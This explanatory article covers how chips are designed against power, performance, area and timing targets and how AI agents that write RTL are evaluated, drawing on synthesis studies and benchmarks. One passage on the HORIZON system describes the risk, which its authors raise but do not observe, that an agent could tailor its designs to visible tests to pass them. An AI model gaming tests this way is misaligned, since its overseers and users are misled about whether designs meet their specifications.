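# Power, performance, area and timing targets for AI agents that design hardware

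## How a chip is designed and which targets it must meet

A digital chip is an electronic circuit that stores and transforms binary numbers. Large chips contain billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand. Engineers instead describe the circuit in code, and electronic design automation (EDA) software works out the transistors, their positions and the wiring. Since about 2023, researchers and EDA companies have been building AI agents that write and revise the code and run the EDA software.

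A chip has to compute the right outputs at a set clock speed, on a limited area of silicon and within a power budget. Engineers abbreviate the three physical requirements as PPA, for power, performance and area. They matter from the start of a project. *Open-source PDKs and EDA tooling recommendations* (Multanen, Karkee and colleagues, 2026) describes how design teams estimate all three while comparing architectures, before anyone writes detailed code.

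### Registers, combinational logic and the clock

A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers is small enough to follow from idea to finished chip. Schoeberl (2026), in *Introduction to Chip Design Using Open-Source Tools*, builds one with three registers, one for each input and one for the sum. A register is a row of flip-flops, each of which stores one bit, so the three 8-bit registers use 24 flip-flops.

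The gates between the input registers and the output register do the adding. They form combinational logic, which has no memory, so its outputs depend only on its present inputs.

The clock is a signal that synchronizes the circuit by switching between 0 and 1 at a steady rate. Each time it rises, the input registers store a new pair of numbers, and the output register stores the sum of the previous pair. The gates then have until the next rise to compute the new sum.

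They need that time because gates and wires both delay signals. If the clock rises before the last bit of the sum has settled, the output register may store a wrong number, even though the design's logic is correct. The slowest route between registers, known as the critical path, therefore limits how fast the clock can run. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) gives the example of a critical path that takes 0.2 nanoseconds. A 5 GHz clock rises every 0.2 nanoseconds, so at that speed the circuit would have no margin for variation in manufacturing. Schoeberl's adder has a much easier deadline of 20 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 50 MHz.

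### From specification to silicon

Design starts with a specification, a document that states what the circuit should do, how it connects to its surroundings and which physical targets it must meet. For the adder, a sentence or two would be enough. The sum of two 8-bit numbers can need nine bits, but Schoeberl's output has only eight, so any total above 255 wraps around to a smaller number. A good specification would state whether this is intended.

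An engineer then writes the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. RTL describes what each register stores at every clock edge and what the logic between registers computes. The central line in the adder's Verilog file is `reg_sum <= reg_a + reg_b`. The plus sign specifies an addition but not which gates will perform it.

The next step is simulation, in which a program called a functional testbench feeds input numbers to a simulated copy of the circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Simulation produces a report of passes and failures, and often a waveform file that records the value of every signal over time.

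Synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, a file that lists logic cells and the connections between them. The cells come from a library of ready-made parts for a particular manufacturing process. Schoeberl uses the library for SKY130, an open 130-nanometre process. In the first synthesis report, the adder has 60 cells, 24 of which are flip-flops. Because a synthesis tool can introduce mistakes, engineers then use equivalence checking to prove formally that the netlist and the RTL behave identically.

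The steps so far make up the front end. The back end begins with place and route, which turns the netlist into a physical layout. The tools fix the outline of the block and its power wiring, position each cell, build the network that distributes the clock, and draw the remaining wires. According to OCDCpro's *Digital Flow*, a stage-by-stage guide, placement and routing each write their results to a layout file in DEF format. Extraction then estimates the resistance and capacitance of the wires and writes them to another file, commonly in SPEF format. A timing tool can account for realistic wire delays only after this step.

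Sign-off is the final set of checks before manufacture. One check compares the shapes in the layout with the factory's rules on widths and spacings. Another confirms that the layout connects the cells as the netlist specifies. Static timing analysis (STA) calculates, without simulation, whether signals arrive before their deadlines, and a separate analysis covers power. If the reports from all the checks are clean, the team exports the layout as a GDSII file, which describes the geometric shapes on every layer of the chip, and sends it to the factory. The free software that Schoeberl uses takes a block as small as the adder from RTL to GDSII in 74 steps, which take about a minute in total.

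The factory makes a set of masks from the GDSII file, one for each pattern it has to print, and uses them to build the circuit on silicon wafers. Large projects usually have to repeat some of the design steps. A timing failure in the layout can send engineers back to the RTL, and Wong and colleagues describe modern projects as managing dozens of such loops at once.

### Power, performance, area and timing

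Area is the amount of silicon a circuit occupies, usually measured in square micrometres for a small block. It matters mainly because a larger chip costs more to make. Power is the energy the circuit uses per second. Part of it goes into switching signals between 0 and 1, and part leaks through transistors even when nothing switches. Performance mostly means clock speed, though the number of clock cycles a task takes also matters. Timing is the requirement that every signal arrive by its deadline at the chosen clock speed. A timing report gives the result as slack, which is how long before its deadline a signal arrives. Negative slack means the signal is late.

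The same cell's speed and leakage vary with small differences in manufacturing, the supply voltage and the temperature. Engineers call a particular combination of these conditions a corner. A design has to meet its timing targets at the slow corner and stay within its power budget at the corner where it leaks most.

A tutorial for OpenROAD, a free place-and-route tool, gives example results for a small processor called ibex with a target clock period of 17.4 nanoseconds. The finished layout has a cell area of 191,262 square micrometres and an estimated power of about 32 milliwatts. Its worst slack is −0.99 nanoseconds, which means at least one signal arrives almost a nanosecond too late. The software still ran to the end and wrote a GDSII file, so a completed layout is not evidence that a circuit meets its timing.

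The targets conflict with each other, as the adder illustrates. The simplest way to add two binary numbers is the pencil-and-paper method, which works one column at a time from the right and carries to the left whenever a column overflows. In hardware, adding two eight-bit numbers this way takes eight one-bit adders in a row. In the worst case, a carry starts in the first column and has to travel through all eight before the sum is final.

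A faster design splits the numbers into a lower and an upper half of four bits each. It contains two copies of the adder for the upper half, one with a carry input of 1 and one with a carry input of 0, and both run at the same time as the lower half. When the carry from the lower half is known, four small selector cells pass on the correct answer. The longest route now runs through four one-bit adders and a selector, so the delay falls to somewhat more than half of what it was. The design needs twelve one-bit adders instead of eight, plus the four selectors. The extra cells take up area, leak current, and use energy in every cycle to calculate an answer that is discarded.

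Which adder is better depends on the targets. At 50 MHz the slow version would probably be fast enough, and the fast version's extra cells would be a waste. At a much higher clock speed, the fast version might be the only one that works.

Synthesis and layout tools make choices like this one throughout a design. They can also swap a cell for a larger version that drives its output harder and leaks more. In the OpenROAD tutorial, the tools process a small circuit called gcd twice from the same RTL, once with a setting for speed and once with a setting for area. The final area is 4,295 square micrometres with the speed setting and 4,074 with the area setting, about 5% less. Some changes improve several measures together. For example, removing one of two parts that compute the same thing saves area and power and may not reduce speed. But once a design has few such redundancies left, improving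 one measure usually worsens another.

### What a hardware design agent is

A hardware design agent is a language model with access to a project's files and design tools. The model edits a file, runs a tool, reads the report and decides what to change next. It repeats these steps until the results meet the instructions or it runs out of time or money. An agent asked to double the adder's clock speed might rewrite the addition in the split form described above, simulate it to check the sums, run synthesis and timing analysis, and try another structure if the slack is still negative.

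Chip designers used machine learning before language models, but mostly inside tools with one predefined job, such as placing cells. Language models can take in specifications, code and error logs together and act on all of them. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 agent systems, with one from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. Their tasks vary widely. VerilogCoder writes RTL from a specification in ordinary language, RTLFixer repairs faulty RTL, and ChatEDA runs the whole sequence from RTL to GDSII.

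The three largest EDA companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, also sell agents, and the speed-ups they advertise are their own or their customers' figures. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which an established, deterministic tool checks whatever the model proposes. The number of attempts an agent can make depends on how long these tools take to run. Simulating a small block takes seconds or minutes, but Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that some back-end tools need days to weeks for a single run.

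What an agent can change depends on which files it may edit, and three kinds matter most:

- RTL files, which define the circuit itself.
- Timing constraints, usually in a format called SDC, which define the clocks and the deadlines that the timing tool should assume. For ibex, the tutorial's constraint file needs little more than one line that sets the 17.4-nanosecond clock.
- Tool settings, which control matters such as how densely to pack the cells and whether synthesis should favour speed or area.

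Editing any of these files can change the numbers in the final reports, but only an edit to the RTL changes what the circuit is supposed to compute. Editing the constraints changes the requirements that the timing tool checks the circuit against. The files must also agree with one another. Liu and colleagues note that an out-of-date constraint file can lead to timing violations even when the netlist is correct.

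### Why errors are expensive

A software company can often fix a fault by sending out an update. Some chip faults can also be fixed by changing the software that runs on the chip, but others require new masks and another round of manufacture, known as a respin. Wong and colleagues put the cost of one set of masks for an advanced process at tens of millions of dollars, and the wait for finished wafers at two to four months. A small repair may need only some new masks, while a major revision usually needs a full set.

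Most chips made for a specific purpose now need a respin, which means revising the design and manufacturing it again. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, from Siemens EDA and the Wilson Research Group, only 5% of respondents working on such chips said the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA reports that the new survey had 604 participants, 320 of them on this kind of project, so 5% is about 16 people.

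The fall is large. Harry Foster, the Siemens EDA scientist who presented the results, had earlier told Semiconductor Engineering, in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, that the historical rate was around 30%. However, the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) advises against treating results from before and after the change as exact equivalents. The 2024 and 2026 figures are easier to compare because both come from the newer method. Some respins are also expected. A Synopsys director told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four.

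Foster warns against attributing the lower success rate to a single cause, such as a shortage of engineers, schedule pressure or larger designs, and states that the study does not establish that any one factor caused it. This includes AI tools. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) found that 82.8% of participants use AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% call it broadly integrated. These are the study's first figures on AI use, so there are no earlier ones to compare with the decline in the success rate.

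Respondents report that errors in logic and function remain a major cause of respins. Foster's list also includes problems with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. A chip can fail because of power, clocking or timing even if its RTL describes the right computation.

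## What a functional testbench checks and what it cannot see

A design can pass simulation and still have timing or power faults, because the simulator works from RTL, which normally doesn't specify particular gates, wires or voltages. A functional testbench checks only output values and has no information to calculate a gate's delay, area or energy use.

### How RTL simulation treats time

Siemens' *New RTL Modeling Constructs in Verilog* (2025) republishes a 1992 paper in which the engineer Dave Rich explains how a Verilog simulator works. RTL models generally define time in steps no finer than a clock cycle. Within a step, the simulator keeps a queue of events, such as a change in a signal's value, and processes them one at a time. When a gate's output changes, the simulator adds everything that depends on that output to the queue. Simulated time advances only when the queue is empty,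 and then it jumps to the next scheduled event, typically the next clock edge. A signal therefore settles at the same simulated time whether it passes through 3 gates or 300.

Suppose two registers, A and B, should swap values at each clock edge. If the simulator updated A first, B would receive A's new value, and both would end up the same. Rich added the `<=` assignment to Verilog, which avoids this. The simulator reads both old values immediately but updates the registers only after the queue is empty.

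In a real circuit, the swap works only if each flip-flop's output changes slowly enough for its neighbour to store the old value. *Modelling Zero-Delay Components* (Greaves, 2008) presents the read-then-update rule as a way to get the correct behaviour from a model with no numerical delays. The simulation therefore produces the values of a correctly timed circuit, even if the real circuit's timing is wrong.

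Engineers can write delays in Verilog, but synthesis ignores them, so they don't affect the hardware. Verilator, a free simulator, has a mode that ignores them too, and according to its manual, *Input Languages*, it skips Verilog's built-in timing checks in every mode. Testbenches mostly use delays to space out their inputs. MCADCafe's *The Comparator/MUX Example*, a textbook chapter, tests a small circuit by waiting one time unit after each input. The testbench never defines the unit, so it could be "nanoseconds or days", in the chapter's words, and the results would be the same.

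### Two adders with the same test results

A 32-bit adder shows how much a functional test can leave out. Engineers call the pencil-and-paper design a ripple-carry adder. Column *i* receives one bit from each number, aᵢ and bᵢ, and a carry cᵢ from the column to its right. It passes on a carry according to this rule:

cᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ OR (pᵢ AND cᵢ), where gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ, and pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ

A column generates a carry by itself (g) when both bits are 1. It propagates a carry (p) when exactly one bit is 1, so it produces a carry only if it receives one. In the worst case, a carry crosses about 32 stages.

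A parallel-prefix adder calculates g and p for all columns at once and then merges neighbouring columns into groups. An upper group H and a lower group L combine as follows:

G = G_H OR (P_H AND G_L), and P = P_H AND P_L

The merged group generates a carry if its upper half does, or if its lower half generates one and its upper half passes it on. Each level of merging doubles the group size, so going from 1 column to 32 takes five levels. *BROAD* (2026), a paper on doing arithmetic inside memory chips, gives the general formula for Kogge–Stone, a common prefix design, as log₂ n levels for n bits, rounded up.

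Adding 1 to 4,294,967,295, which is 32 ones in binary, starts a carry in the lowest column that passes through all the others, and the 32-bit result is 0. In an RTL simulation, both adders produce that 0 in the same clock cycle. They also agree on every other pair of inputs, so any correct testbench passes both. Equivalence checking would not distinguish them either. It covers all inputs, but *Fast STA Prediction-based Gate-level Timing Simulation* (Ahmad and Ciesielski, 2014) notes that it compares only the function of two designs, not their timing.

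The two circuits are physically very different. In *Fast Bipartitioned Hybrid Adder Utilizing Carry Select and Carry Lookahead Logic*, Balasubramanian and Maskell (2024) synthesized a range of 32-bit adders with the same 28-nanometre cell library and tested each with about 1,000 random inputs, one every 4 nanoseconds. The carry-select adder in the table works like the split 8-bit adder described earlier, but with four groups of eight bits.

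| 32-bit adder | Area (µm²) | Longest delay (ns) | Power (µW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 166 | 3.40 | 42 |
| Carry-select | 841 | 1.16 | 79 |
| Kogge–Stone | 1,189 | 0.73 | 85 |

The Kogge–Stone adder is almost five times as fast as the ripple-carry adder, takes up seven times the area and uses twice the power. None of these figures came from comparing outputs. Separate tools calculated the area and delay from the netlist and the cell library. The simulation contributed to the power figure by recording how often each signal switched, but another tool had to convert that record into microwatts.

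With a clock period of 1 nanosecond, the ripple-carry adder would sometimes produce wrong sums, but its RTL tests would still pass. *TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that repair timing, calls a design that misses its timing unusable even if it is functionally correct. With a period of 5 nanoseconds, the ripple-carry adder would be the better choice. An agent that receives only test results has no basis for choosing between the adders.

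### Simulating gates with realistic delays

Engineers can also simulate the netlist, in which the gates are known. Ahmad and Ciesielski describe several ways to do this. The simplest gives the cells no delay, and another gives every cell a delay of one time unit, so neither contains real timing information. In the most detailed version, a timing tool writes each cell's calculated delay to a standard delay format (SDF) file, and the simulator applies those delays. After place and route, the file can also include wire delays. With this method, called back-annotation, a signal that arrives too late can cause a visible failure in simulation.

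However, the failure appears only if the test inputs send a signal down the slow path. In the ripple-carry adder, a carry from the lowest column reaches the highest one only if all 30 columns in between pass it on. With random inputs, each column does so half the time. Fewer than one random pair of numbers in a billion would send a carry through the whole chain, so a test with 1,000 random pairs would almost certainly miss the failure.

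The textbook chapter from MCADCafe shows the same problem in a much smaller circuit, which outputs the minimum of two 3-bit numbers. Its testbench goes through all 64 possible input pairs in order. In a simulation of the netlist with cell delays, the output took at most 3.17 nanoseconds to settle, but static timing analysis gave a longest delay of 4.06 nanoseconds.

The chapter attributes this gap to its simplified cell models, which leave out the extra delay a cell has when it drives other cells. The inputs were also incomplete. The delay depends on the change from one input pair to the next, and a run through 64 pairs covers only 63 of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible transitions. In a simulation with fuller cell models and a transition that the original sequence had skipped, the output took 4.15 nanoseconds to settle.

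Realistic delays also make simulation slow. In their 2014 experiments, Ahmad and Ciesielski needed 172 minutes to simulate an encryption circuit with an area equivalent to about 18,400 simple gates. They cut this to 37 minutes by applying detailed delays only to the part that contained the slowest path. They write that engineers usually simulate the timing-critical blocks of large chips with a few test inputs, which often leaves timing bugs undetected.

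Gate-level simulation is still useful for checking that a chip resets and powers up properly, and for testing connections between parts that do not share a clock, which static timing analysis cannot handle. It can also expose mistakes in the constraints that engineers wrote for the timing tool. For ordinary paths between registers, static timing analysis is more thorough because it calculates the slack on every constrained path without test inputs.

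### Clock cycles and nanoseconds

A testbench can measure latency in clock cycles, counted from an input to its result. Converting that count into time requires multiplying by the clock period, which the testbench cannot determine. Suppose one multiplier needs four cycles and its long paths force a clock period of 3 nanoseconds, while another needs six cycles and can run with a period of 1 nanosecond. The first takes 12 nanoseconds per result and the second takes 6, although the first looks faster in simulation.

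A testbench that counts cycles can even reject an improvement. Engineers often shorten a slow path by adding a pipeline stage, which is a row of registers in the middle of the path. With one, the 32-bit ripple-carry adder could add the lower 16 bits in one cycle and the upper 16 in the next. A carry would then cross only about 16 bit positions per cycle, so the clock could run almost twice as fast, and the adder could still accept a new pair of numbers every cycle. Each sum would arrive one cycle later, however, and a testbench that checks for it at the original cycle would report an error.

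*TicTacBench* gives an example from RTLLM, a widely used set of RTL design tasks. In the width_8to16 task, the testbench requires the "valid" output to be 0 at one fixed moment and requires a particular 16-bit word at another. An agent cannot change the latency of this circuit without failing the test, even if the change would fix a timing violation.

A strict test is reasonable if the surrounding circuit needs the result in a particular cycle. The specification has to state whether the latency may change. Wang, Fang and colleagues therefore divide their 30 tasks into 25 that must keep the same latency and 5 that allow a stated number of extra cycles. Their checker shifts the outputs by the permitted amount before comparing them, and rejects any other change in latency.

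The benchmark in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is more lenient. It compares the outputs of the original and modified versions of a pipelined design at every offset from 0 to 16 cycles, and the modified version passes if the outputs match at any one of them. This avoids penalizing a legitimate pipeline stage, but it could also accept a delay that the rest of a real chip would not tolerate.

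### HORIZON's perfect functional score

By mid-2026, agents could pass nearly all the functional tests in common RTL benchmarks. The clearest case is HORIZON, an NVIDIA system described in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). A person writes a document that states the goal, background knowledge, evaluation method and success criteria. An agent turns this into a project with a program that runs the evaluation. The system then works without human help. In each iteration, the agent edits the files, runs the evaluation, and either saves the new version if it passes or logs the failure.

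Yu and colleagues ran HORIZON with GPT-5.3 on ChipBench, RTLLM, Verilog-Eval and nine categories of the newer CVDP benchmark. The tasks included writing RTL from a specification, completing and modifying existing code, fixing bugs and writing parts of testbenches. A task counted as solved when the output passed the benchmark's own tests.

After the first iteration, HORIZON had solved 47.8% of all tasks. This is not the model's single-attempt success rate, because the agent could leave exploration and repairs for later iterations. Results at this point ranged from 86.2% on Verilog-Eval to 0% in the CVDP category for code clean-up and quality improvement. Verilog-Eval then reached 100% within two iterations, while CVDP's code-completion tasks started at 3.2% and took 82 iterations. Every benchmark eventually reached 100%, although this counts one failed ChipBench task as solved because Yu and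 colleagues found that its specification and tests contradicted each other. The whole run used about 210 million tokens, roughly 91% of which were repeated input that the model provider had cached.

HORIZON judged success with the same tests it learned from. The agent could read the simulator's messages and the records of each failure, then try again until those tests passed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it could have tailored its RTL to the tests, so a pass may mean only that a design "satisfies the visible harness under the exposed traces" (the harness is the set of programs that runs and scores the tests). They raise this as a risk and do not report observing it. The risk is still a reason to treat 100% as a score on known tests and not as proof that all the designs meet their specifications.

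They recommend that future benchmarks give agents useful feedback during the work but reserve some checks, such as hidden random tests, independent reference models or formal equivalence checks, for the final score. SWE-bench, a benchmark for repairing software, already withholds its scoring tests until the agent submits its answer.

Hidden tests would make it harder to fit a design to the harness, but they would not measure the design's area, delay or power. Yu and colleagues state that current RTL benchmarks do not fully represent PPA trade-offs, and they leave the quality of the synthesized circuits to future work. The study reports no area, delay or power figures, even for the CVDP category on code clean-up and quality improvement.

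HORIZON's results on test writing show why the choice of success condition matters. In one CVDP category, the agent had to write inputs that exercise a given design. All the tasks passed, but the inputs covered an average of 97.9% of each design rather than 100%, because HORIZON stopped working on a task as soon as it passed. Similarly, an agent that only has to pass a functional test has no reason to continue once the outputs are right, however large or slow the circuit is.

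Most of HORIZON's evaluations finished quickly, whereas back-end tools can take days or weeks to measure a large design. Synthesis alone gives physical feedback sooner. *VeriAgent* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the testbench first and, once the design passes, uses synthesis tools to obtain its delay, area and power. With Gemini 3 Pro, the system solved 98.1% of Verilog-Eval's human-written problems, and the paper concludes that functional scores on current benchmarks are close to their ceiling. Physical results still varied among functionally correct designs. For a circuit that adds up a series of inputs, the system produced correct versions measuring 212 square micrometres with GPT-4o and 144 with Gemini 3 Pro.

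## How synthesis produces gates and an area figure

A circuit's area depends on the cells a synthesis tool chooses, so two tools can report different figures for the same RTL file. Yosys, a free tool used in many studies of agents, documents each of its steps. Commercial tools such as Synopsys Design Compiler usually produce better results, but users cannot inspect or change the tools' algorithms.

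### From RTL to gates

The tool first parses the RTL, reading the text and building a tree of the operations in it. The next step is elaboration, which YosysHQ's *Synthesis starter*, a tutorial from the company that maintains Yosys, describes as connecting the design's modules and converting blocks of code into registers and logic. An addition of any width is still a single block at this point. Libre-Chip's *Typical Phases of a Synthesis Flow* places a first round of optimization here, in which the tool computes constants in advance and lets operations share a block.

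The tool then breaks the large blocks into logic on single bits and stores the result as a Boolean network. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (Ouyang, Luo et al., 2026) describes a common form, the and-inverter graph. Every node in the graph is a two-input AND, and any connection can invert its signal. AND and NOT are enough to build every other Boolean operation. For example, x OR y equals NOT (NOT x AND NOT y). The number of nodes is a rough estimate of area, and the number of levels on the longest path is a rough estimate of delay.

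The tool then optimizes this network again. Rewriting replaces a few nodes with a smaller group that computes the same function. Balancing rearranges nodes to reduce the number of levels. For example, it can turn ((a AND b) AND c) AND d, which has three levels, into (a AND b) AND (c AND d), which has two. Both use three nodes. The tool also merges duplicate logic, including copies that engineers added to protect against faults.

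The network contains no real cells until technology mapping replaces its parts with cells from the library. YosysHQ's *Technology mapping* advises mapping the registers first, because mapping them can add inverters to the surrounding logic. Yosys then passes the logic to a program called ABC, which looks for a set of cells that covers the whole network. One cell can cover several nodes and inversions, so a network usually has many possible covers with different areas and delays.

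Finally, ABC adjusts the cells to meet the clock. It inserts buffers, enlarges cells where signals would miss the delay target and shrinks cells to save area where there is time to spare. YosysHQ's *Technology mapping* lists these steps for runs that include a constraints file. OCDCpro's example synthesis script has no such file, so it would report an area for cells that have not been resized for a specific clock speed.

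### Adding up the cells

A cell library file, commonly in the Liberty format, gives each cell's area and logic function, the electrical load of each input, and tables that tools use to calculate delay and power. Each file normally describes the cells at one corner.

The area figure is a sum over the types of cell in the netlist:

area = n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + n₃a₃ + …

Here n is the number of cells of one type and a is the area of one such cell. The finished block will be larger than this, for several reasons:

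- Wires need room. If the cells can fill only 70% of the floor before routing becomes too crowded, 1,000 square micrometres of cells need about 1,430 square micrometres of silicon, and the other 30% holds no logic.
- The buffers that distribute the clock are missing, because the tools normally add them during place and route.
- Large memories usually come as ready-made blocks from a separate generator. If the library file doesn't give a block's area, the sum leaves it out. If the RTL describes the memory as an ordinary array, synthesis may build it from flip-flops, which take up far more space than a proper memory block.

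Some studies report only the number of cells, which is a poorer measure than area because a small inverter counts the same as a flip-flop several times its size. *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (Lu et al., 2026) gives figures for 36 small designs, each of which engineers wrote in a less efficient and a more efficient version. With Yosys, the more efficient version of a multiply-accumulate circuit had less than 1% fewer cells (529 instead of 532) but 15% less area. With Design Compiler, the more efficient version of an address calculator had more cells (82 instead of 78) but about 4% less area.

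### Two adders or one

Suppose a circuit has to output either a + b or a + c, depending on a select signal, and all the numbers have eight bits. The circuit can compute both sums and select one, or it can select b or c first and add it to a, which needs only one adder.

This example uses invented cell figures and a ripple-carry adder made of eight one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder has an area of 5 square micrometres and a delay of 0.1 nanoseconds, so a carry takes 0.8 nanoseconds to cross all eight. A one-bit selector has an area of 2 square micrometres and a delay of 0.08 nanoseconds. The numbers a, b and c all arrive at time 0.

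| | Two adders, then selector | Selector, then one adder |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit adders | 16 | 8 |
| One-bit selectors | 8 | 8 |
| Area (µm²) | 96 | 56 |
| Result ready if the select signal arrives at 0 ns | 0.88 ns | 0.88 ns |
| Result ready if the select signal arrives at 0.8 ns | 0.88 ns | 1.68 ns |

Sharing the adder saves 40 square micrometres, or 42%. If the select signal is available from the start, sharing adds no delay, because b passes through one adder and one selector in either design. If the select signal is the result of a slow calculation, the shared adder can't start until it arrives, and the result comes 0.8 nanoseconds later. The shared version would then miss a 1-nanosecond clock period but comfortably meet a 2-nanosecond one.

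An agent could make this change in the RTL, but Yosys can also make it. YosysHQ's *opt_share* describes a step that merges two blocks of the same type if they have a common input and a common selector, then moves the selector in front. In Debian's *opt.ys*, an outline of Yosys's optimization loop, this step runs only with the `-full` option. YosysHQ's *share* documents a separate command that looks for shareable blocks more generally, but by default considers only large ones. The agent's rewrite appears to save 42% if the synthesis run has no step that catches this case. If it has one, both versions of the RTL may end up with one adder, and the rewrite then saves nothing.

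### What an area figure depends on

An area figure depends on the synthesis tool, cell library, clock target and effort setting as well as the circuit. The library's effect is the most obvious, since cells for a 7-nanometre process are far smaller than cells for a 130-nanometre one.

Optimization effort alone can reduce area substantially. *RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026) optimized a 16-bit floating-point multiplier with an agent that rewrites the design and also chooses how to synthesize parts of it. The full system reduced the area from 116 to 77 square micrometres in a 7-nanometre library. The paper also left the original code unchanged and gave its logic 700 separate optimization runs of 20 minutes each, about 230 hours of computing in total, which reduced the area to 89. About two thirds of the saving therefore required no change to the RTL. Doubling the length of each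 run saved only one more square micrometre, so the rest of the saving probably did need a different design.

The clock target can affect whether one design looks better than another. With a clock period of 1 nanosecond and Design Compiler's high-effort mode, 35 of the 36 more efficient versions in Lu and colleagues' benchmark beat their counterparts. At 0.1 nanoseconds, which is extremely demanding for the 45-nanometre library they used, only 24 did. The other 12 were better on one measure and worse on another.

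Changing the synthesis tool can reverse a result. For the benchmark's add_sub circuit, the more efficient version reduced the area from 183 to 130 square micrometres with Design Compiler, a commercial tool, but increased it from 164 to 203 with Yosys. An agent using feedback from Yosys would have rejected an edit that saves 29% of the area with Design Compiler.

*When Is RTL Better?* (Hou and Pan, 2026) treats two area figures as comparable only if each comes with a record of its source code, constraints and tool version.

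### Whether gains survive a stronger tool

Many early studies of RTL optimization measured their gains with Yosys. *RTLRewriter* (2024), one of the first, published inefficient designs paired with versions improved by experienced engineers. Lu and colleagues managed to synthesize 43 of these pairs and checked how often the improved version was really better. The Design Compiler results in the table are for a 1-nanosecond clock period.

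| Tool and setting | Better | Same | Mixed | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys | 24 | 13 | – | 6 |
| Design Compiler, standard effort | 16 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Design Compiler, high effort | 13 | 21 | 1 | 8 |

Over half the improved versions were better with Yosys, but fewer than a third were with Design Compiler's strongest setting. Part of this drop comes from a change of measure, because Lu and colleagues compared only cell counts for Yosys but power, timing and area for Design Compiler. The two Design Compiler rows use the same measures, and the number of pairs with identical results rose from 13 to 21 between them.

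Rewrites by language models showed a similar pattern. Of 13 designs rewritten by GPT-4, 6 were better with Yosys and 3 with Design Compiler at high effort. Of 12 rewritten by *RTLRewriter*'s own system, 8 were better with Yosys and 3 with Design Compiler at high effort.

Lu and colleagues attribute much of this to artificial inefficiencies in the original designs. One example adds a and b, makes one copy of the sum by adding 0 and another by multiplying by 1, then adds the copies. The improved version doubles the sum. A good synthesis tool removes the useless operations anyway, so a model gets credit for work that the tool would have done.

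They wrote their own benchmark, RTL-OPT, to avoid this. Its inefficient designs are plausible code that misses a real optimization, such as sharing hardware between operations or using fewer bits where full precision is unnecessary. In one task, the better version replaces a multiplication with a table of precomputed answers, which reduces area by 14% and power by 12%. At high synthesis effort, 35 of the 36 human improvements still hold, so good RTL matters even with a strong synthesis tool. The language models they tested, all now well out of date, did much worse than the engineers. The best of them, DeepSeek R1, improved on the inefficient version in 15 of the 36 tasks and beat the engineers in 5, but 39% of its designs failed the functional check.

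In *CktEvo*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison on larger designs, including processors and network controllers. Their system used DeepSeek-V3 to edit 11 projects and accepted an edit only after a formal equivalence check. With Yosys providing the feedback, it reduced the product of area and delay by an average of 10.5%. When they repeated the search with Design Compiler at high effort, the reduction was 1.77%. The commercial tool often turned the original and the edited code into the same netlist.

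A security module in this set shows where the difference comes from. With Yosys, the edits cut its longest delay from 11.6 to 7.6 nanoseconds. Design Compiler had already reached 2.9 nanoseconds with the original code, and the edits did not improve on that. In an audio circuit, however, the system cut the delay by almost 11% even with Design Compiler.

In *Dr. RTL*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 20 real designs against a leading commercial tool. On average, the agent reduced the worst timing violation by 21% and the area by 6%.

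The RTL edits most likely to make a difference after synthesis are those that change a circuit's structure in a way the synthesis tool would not. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, a processor's adder had 65 levels of logic. Adjusting the synthesis algorithm reduced this to 61, while rewriting the RTL as a carry-select adder reduced it to 45. For control logic in the same processor, the adjusted algorithm reduced the depth from 13 levels to 11, while rewriting the RTL did not reduce it. These figures come from ABC, however, and commercial tools can often choose a faster adder structure by themselves.

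### Predicting the effect of an edit

Agents can write new versions of a design in minutes, but a strong synthesis tool may need hours to measure each one. An agent that could tell from the code which version will be smallest would save a lot of time. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Delta*, tested whether agents can do this, using 43 existing designs that ranged from small blocks to processors with more than three million cells. Coding agents wrote six to eight variants of each design, 330 in total. Each variant made a real change to the design, such as a different number of steps per multiplication, and passed the functional tests. Cai and colleagues then synthesized all the variants with Design Compiler at high effort.

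The median difference in area between a variant and its original was only 7.1% overall and just over 2% for the largest designs. Small edits can cause disproportionately large changes during synthesis, and these were often large enough that no quicker evaluation method could detect such differences.

Four agents had to pick the smallest variant that met the clock target. They could read the code changes and the original design's synthesis logs but could not run the commercial tool. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with the right pick for 63% of the designs, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 58%. Guessing would have been right about 13% of the time, so the agents learned something from the code. But where the two best variants were within 2% of each other, the four agents together got 30 of 46 picks wrong.

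Lower-effort synthesis did not solve the problem either. Yosys identified the right variant for 58% of all the designs, but only 17% of the large ones. Design Compiler at medium effort reached 77%, but took longer in total than the high-effort runs it was supposed to replace. Cai and colleagues excluded any design whose variants all gave identical results, so these percentages might have been slightly different with a less selective benchmark.

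Stopping a high-effort run partway because the area looks too large is also risky. Early in a run, the area can grow to 2.8 times its final value, and a variant that looks large at this stage can still end up the smallest. Cai and colleagues found that variants of the same design tend to grow in similar ways, so their system, DiffScope, uses the completed run of the original design as a guide. If the original measured 2,000 square micrometres at some stage and finished at 1,000, a variant that measures 2,200 at the same stage should finish at around 1,100. DiffScope lowers this estimate by a safety margin derived from runs of unrelated designs, and stops the variant only if the lowered estimate is still clearly larger than the area of the best finished variant.

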